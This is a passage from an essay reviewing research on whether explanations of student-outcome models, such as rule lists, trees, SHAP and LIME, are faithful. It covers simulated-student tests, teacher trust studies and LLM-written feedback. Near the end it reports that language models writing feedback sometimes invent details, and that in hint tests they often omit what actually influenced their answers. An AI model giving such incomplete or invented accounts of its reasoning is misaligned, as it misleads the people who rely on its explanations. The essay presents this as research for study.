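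Published work on education comes close to this kind of test but does not plant a cue. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses deletion tests on lesson transcripts to compare language models' reasons for teaching-quality scores with SHAP scores. It notes that no one had systematically compared the faithfulness of the two in education. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examines essay scoring in 25 language models by reading their internal activity and intervening on it, rather than on the essay.

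*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a test for language models that rank summaries, which would also suit marking. The test changes an irrelevant cue while keeping the texts the same, and a model passes only if its ranking and its stated reasons both stay the same. The paper treats this as a practical substitute for faithfulness, but a model can fail the test even when its explanation is faithful. For example, a model would fail if it lowered a mark because of the student's name and gave that as the reason.

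### A test with simulated students

Known-answer tests of models that predict student outcomes seem to be rare. A test that treats rules, tree ensembles and neural networks alike would not be hard to run. Suppose simulated students differ only in quiz average (ten bands), attendance rate (ten bands), last login (five bands) and gender (two values), which gives only 1,000 possible students. In one version of the data, students fail if their quiz average is below 50% and their attendance is below 60%. In the other, the attendance threshold is 60% for girls and 80% for boys, so an accurate model has to use gender. In both versions, a random 10% of the outcomes are reversed to add noise.

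The researcher trains a rule list, a single tree, XGBoost and a neural network on the same records. Each model then predicts the outcome for all 1,000 possible students, once with the recorded gender and once with the other. This shows exactly when gender changes that model's prediction, whatever the model has learned. If a model had learned the second version perfectly, gender would change its prediction for 100 of the 1,000 students.

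Every model gets its usual explanation and also a common one, such as KernelSHAP with all 16 sets of features and the same background students. Without the common explanation, the researcher could not tell whether a difference came from the model or from the explanation method, which was the problem with the Estonian comparison. The researcher then counts how often each explanation includes gender when gender matters and when it does not. For attributions, "includes" could mean that gender is among the top two features. Because there are so few possible students, a computer can also list every sufficient reason for every prediction, even for the neural network.

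Rule-based models would not automatically do better than neural models in such a test. If changing a student's gender would change a decision tree's prediction, the printed path always includes gender, because a path without it would lead two students who differ only in gender to the same leaf. But a path with redundant tests may include gender when it makes no difference to the prediction, and a rule quoted alone from a rule list may omit gender if an earlier rule tested it.

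Knowledge tracing needs sequences of student answers, which Bayesian knowledge tracing can generate. If a program simulates rectangles and fractions as unrelated skills, answers about rectangles carry no information about skill with fractions. A researcher can then change a rectangle answer, see whether a trained network's prediction about fractions changes, and compare the result with the relevance an explainer assigns to that answer.

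An explainer that passed such tests could still fail on a real dropout model. The planted effect is strong and involves few features, while a real model may combine hundreds of weak and overlapping ones. Failure is more informative if the test measures what the explainer is meant to explain, because an explainer that misses a strong effect among four features is unlikely to find a weak one among 420. Researchers could make the tests more realistic by keeping real student records and replacing only the outcomes with ones from a known formula. The features would then overlap as they do in a real school, and researchers could still check which of them each model used.

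## Evidence from teachers, students and literature reviews

Teachers and students have to use explanations of student models, so researchers have also asked for their opinions. These opinions are good evidence of whether an explanation is convincing, but weak evidence of whether it is faithful.

### What 21 educators trusted

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) compared LIME and SHAP on five pairs of university courses. The courses in each pair differed mainly in one respect, such as language of instruction or number of quizzes. The researchers trained a neural network for each course to predict which students would pass, and LIME and SHAP again picked out different features.

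They then interviewed 26 university educators from technical fields. The first five interviews were pilots, so the results come from the other 21. Ten educators considered a programming course offered both online and as a flipped classroom, where students watch the lectures before class. The other eleven considered online courses in numerical analysis and geomatics. For each course, the educators first chose the features they expected to matter most, then saw three unlabelled charts of feature importance. One chart came from LIME and another from SHAP. For the third, a control, the researchers used the counterfactual method CEM and deliberately switched signs of passing and signs of failing.

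The published percentages imply that this many educators trusted each chart most:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators chose the control in 12 of 42 cases, compared with an average of 14 if they had chosen at random. Only three of the 21 educators trusted the same method for both courses. The educators agreed strongly within two of the four courses, so Swamy and colleagues' conclusion that experts do not agree on which explainer to trust holds across courses but not within every course. The charts had no labels and their order changed, so the educators could judge only the content, which differed from course to course.

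Swamy and colleagues suggest that educators trusted the charts that confirmed their existing beliefs. This is plausible, but the features the educators had chosen beforehand matched the trusted chart in only 26% of cases, and that figure is hard to interpret without the match rate for the rejected charts. The educators may also have been misinformed about one pair of courses. Swamy and colleagues report telling them that the numerical analysis course had few quizzes and the geomatics course had many, but in their data, numerical analysis had 9.1 quizzes per video and geomatics had 3.9.

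The educators saw nothing of the model except the charts, so they could not detect the control's switched signs, and choosing it was not a careless mistake. Even the two genuine explainers disagreed about direction: in the numerical analysis and geomatics courses, starting quizzes early was a good sign according to LIME and a bad one according to SHAP. An educator in this position can only judge plausibility, by asking which chart fits what they know about students. If all 21 had chosen SHAP every time, that would have shown that they found SHAP convincing, but not that it described the networks correctly.

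The interviews also covered what educators would change in a course, and 18 of the 21 had at least one idea. For the programming course, 70% suggested modifying the curriculum, for example by reordering the material, and 55% of answers involved redistributing problems. In the other group, 45.5% of responses involved redistributing problems, and 36.4% of participants wanted shorter videos. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are useful for course design. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, and an experienced teacher might recommend shorter videos anyway.

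Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, cites the disagreement among educators as one reason to move to models that are interpretable by design. It also includes a study of how 56 teachers perceived explanations from such models. There are good reasons for the move, but this disagreement is not a strong one, because teachers can also reject faithful explanations, such as the Estonian rule about keen pupils with good memories.

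### Predicting the model instead of rating the explanation

Forward simulation (predicting the model's output) and counterfactual simulation (finding a change that would alter it) check people's answers against the model itself.

Suppose a model flags every student who has not logged in for more than 14 days. It flags a student with a quiz average of 45% who last logged in 20 days ago. Explanation A gives the low quiz average as the reason, and explanation B gives the last login. Most teachers might prefer A, because quizzes seem closer to learning. A researcher then asks the teachers about a student with a quiz average of 40% who logged in yesterday. Teachers who read A will probably predict a flag, which is wrong. They will also suggest better quiz results when asked how the first student could avoid the flag, but the model would still flag that student. Teachers who read B will get both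 answers right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use an easier-to-score version of counterfactual simulation, in which the researcher alters a record and participants predict the new output. They also describe three precautions. In forward simulation, the test cases should differ from the explained ones, because a LIME explanation can include the predicted probability and so give away the answer. Participants should also make predictions before they see any explanations, as a baseline. The model should be wrong in half of the cases, so that nobody can succeed by guessing the true outcome. This matters especially with teachers, who already know a lot about which students fail.

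A low score in a simulation test does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because participants may have misread it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. People shown fully correct highlighting averaged only 69%, where guessing would give 50%. A high score is not conclusive either, since 11 of the 23 people in this group who scored at least 80% could not name the pattern that the AI used.

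### Rules against weights

The best test of whether rule-based models explain their predictions more faithfully than neural models would give teachers a rule list and a neural network with attributions for the same students. No such comparison seems to exist in education. The closest work is Pinto and Paquette's simulation test for their constrained network, but it covered only that model.

Studies outside education have compared rules with feature weights, but mostly as ways to explain a neural network, so they test the format of the explanation more than the type of model. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared LIME, which gives each feature a weight, with Anchor, which finds an if-then rule that almost guarantees the prediction whenever it applies. On the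 income data, LIME raised students' accuracy at predicting the network's output by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%, and Anchor raised it by 5. Only LIME's gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. Neither method clearly helped with the film reviews.

Like a sufficient reason, an isolated rule gives a condition that is enough for a prediction, but it can't be used to predict the output when that condition isn't met. For example, Anchor explained a positive prediction for a film review by the presence of the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced that word, so the rule no longer applied. A complete rule list would have given them the prediction for the changed review.

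*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger comparison with 340 people. The researchers trained networks to predict wine quality and whether mushrooms were edible, then explained each network with either a small decision tree or a weighted sum. On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. On the wine data, people working from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). The researchers conclude that the better format depends on the data and the task, and that people find rules harder to remember than to read. A teacher who learns a rule list in training and then works without it could have the same difficulty.

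The study also makes it possible to separate the effect of an unfaithful explanation from the effect of misreading it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the test cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. Someone who applied the mushroom tree perfectly would therefore have scored 90%, so participants lost about 11 points by misreading or ignoring the tree, slightly more than the 10 points lost because the tree disagreed with the network. A rule-based model would remove only the loss caused by disagreement. Ordinary teachers may lose more points to misreading or ignoring the explanation than these participants did, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check.

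Counterfactual simulation was harder. On the wine data, participants managed to change the network's prediction in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with rules. The tree's thresholds did not match the points where the network's prediction changed, so a student who moved a value across a threshold might still get the same prediction. This is a good reason not to explain a network with a small tree, but it does not count against a tree that makes the predictions itself.

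However, even readable models can be hard to predict. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that explanations did not help people predict the outputs of linear text classifiers, even though these models' weights describe them exactly. Participants still did only slightly better than random guessing. A linear text classifier may have thousands of weights, one for each word, so it is more like a very long rule list than a short one.

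Some researchers replace the participants with programs to save money. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), programs trained on such tasks did relatively well when given the explanations that also helped people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can bypass the explanation. For example, a language model that has already learned that absent students often fail could predict many flags without using the explanation.

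### Turning scores into feedback

The educators in the interviews asked for more concrete explanations. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2025) responded with *iLLuMinaTE*, a system in which language models write feedback for students. A neural network first predicts from five weeks of activity whether a student will pass. An explainer (LIME, CEM or a counterfactual variant of LIME) then identifies important features. Following instructions based on a theory of how people explain things, a language model selects which of these features to report and rewrites them as short feedback on the student's goal, current progress and next steps.

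The researchers asked 114 university students to choose between three versions of the iLLuMinaTE feedback and one conventional explanation. The students chose an iLLuMinaTE version 89.5% of the time, whereas random choice among the four options would have produced 75%. The preference is still clear, since they chose each iLLuMinaTE version about three times as often, on average, as the conventional explanation. But the students were judging plausibility, and they had less information than the educators did. The researchers told them that the explanations concerned their own performance, but the data came from existing online courses, so they could not compare the feedback with what they had actually done.

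The study also reports that the actions students chose after reading the feedback improved simulated performance by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explainer. The researchers increased the features corresponding to those actions in artificial student records and had a network predict the outcome. The gains show how the network responds to these changes, not whether a real student who followed the advice would learn more.

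An explanation of this kind can be unfaithful if the explainer misdescribes the network or if the language model misdescribes the explainer's output. For example, if the network relies on quiz attempts but LIME attributes its prediction to video pauses, feedback about video pauses would match LIME's output but misdescribe the network. Even if LIME correctly identifies quiz attempts, the language model can add a remark about poor motivation that has no basis in LIME's scores.

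Swamy and colleagues checked only the second step, asking among other things whether the text relied solely on the explainer's results. For seven of the eight sets of instructions, it did in at least 92% of cases. For the eighth, a simple instruction to contrast the outcome with an alternative, it did in only 45% of cases with LIME and 62% to 65% with the other explainers. Perhaps asking for an alternative led the language models to invent details. The researchers did not include this version in the student study.

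These figures come largely from GPT-4o, which also generated some of the texts. Its answers matched those of human annotators 94.7% of the time in a sample of 42 texts, but most answers were "yes", so an annotator that always answered "yes" would also have scored well. None of the four general questions covered whether the text kept the most important features or the direction of their effects. A text that mentioned only LIME's features could therefore omit the top one and still pass.

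Some omissions are deliberate. One set of instructions tells the language model to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. This is sensible for feedback, but if the network relied on gender and the explainer detected it, the language model would tend to leave gender out of the text because of these instructions. Using a readable model instead of the network would eliminate the explainer's errors but not the language model's omissions. In hint tests, language models have also often left out what influenced their own answers.

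### What the reviews found

*Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (Gunasekara and Saarela, 2024) examined ten earlier reviews and reports on models in education. Some discussed the accuracy or fairness of models, but none discussed metrics for the quality of explanations. The older reviews often recommended decision trees because people can understand them, while more recent work favoured complex models with post-hoc explanations. The view that decision trees explain their predictions well therefore seems to have spread without anyone measuring how good those explanations are.

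The result is less negative than it sounds. Several of the ten publications aimed to predict student performance, not to explain the predictions. One covered papers only up to 2015 and another only up to 2017, the year SHAP appeared. Gunasekara and Saarela also cite a broader review in which only one in five studies of explainable AI tested explanations with users, so the problem is not specific to education.

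They recommend judging explanations based on the model itself by measures such as model size, and post-hoc explanations by measures such as fidelity, stability and robustness. This seems reasonable for improving each kind separately, but it would make it impossible to compare rules with neural networks, because a tree would be scored on its size and a network's explanation on its accuracy. Nobody would test whether a teacher could predict what either model will output.

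Practice has changed in some studies. Padi and colleagues ran removal tests in 2026, and Gunasekara and Saarela measured fidelity and stability in their 2025 comparison. It is unclear whether such studies are now typical in education. A new review would also have to sort out the terminology. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explainable AI in general, notes that authors often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. Simply counting the papers that report "fidelity" would therefore mix different kinds of test.

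### Useful without being faithful

A teacher could fairly reply that an explanation can be useful without being fully faithful. Suppose a model flags a student and the explanation wrongly gives quiz results as the reason. The teacher arranges a meeting, asks about the quizzes and learns that the student has started a night job. The explanation was wrong about the model, but it started a helpful conversation and wasted only a few minutes. This works because the teacher would have met any flagged student and the student could correct the mistake.

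The reply fails when the teacher uses the explanation to decide whether to believe the prediction. Suppose the explanation for a flag is that the student has not been logging in. The teacher knows that this student downloads everything and works offline, so she ignores the flag. If the flag was really based on a sharp fall in quiz results, the wrong explanation has led her to dismiss a valid warning. No formal decision is involved, and neither she nor the student is likely to notice the error.

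It also fails when the explanation determines the advice. A teacher might encourage students to start quizzes early because LIME's explanation counts this as a good sign, but if SHAP's explanation is the correct one, the model does not support that advice. Redesigning a course around such a mistake affects every student who takes it, so it does much more harm than one awkward meeting.

Teachers also cannot assume that a mostly correct explanation will be mostly useful. Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region so that it only partly overlapped with what the AI used. With 85% overlap, participants predicted 63% of the AI's decisions correctly, compared with 69% for full overlap, but the study was too small to show whether the difference was real. With 70% overlap, they predicted 54% correctly, which is close to guessing, yet 40% of them still agreed that they understood how the AI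 worked. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that people may not notice when an explanation has stopped helping them.

The standard an explanation must meet depends on what it claims. Shanklin and colleagues make this argument about notices that give consumer credit applicants reasons for an adverse decision, and it applies equally to schools. A teacher can judge a suggestion such as "You may want to ask about the quizzes" by whether it helps. But "The model placed you in the lower course because of your quiz results" is a claim about the model, and a student who wants to appeal the placement needs that claim to be true, however helpful the teacher finds it.
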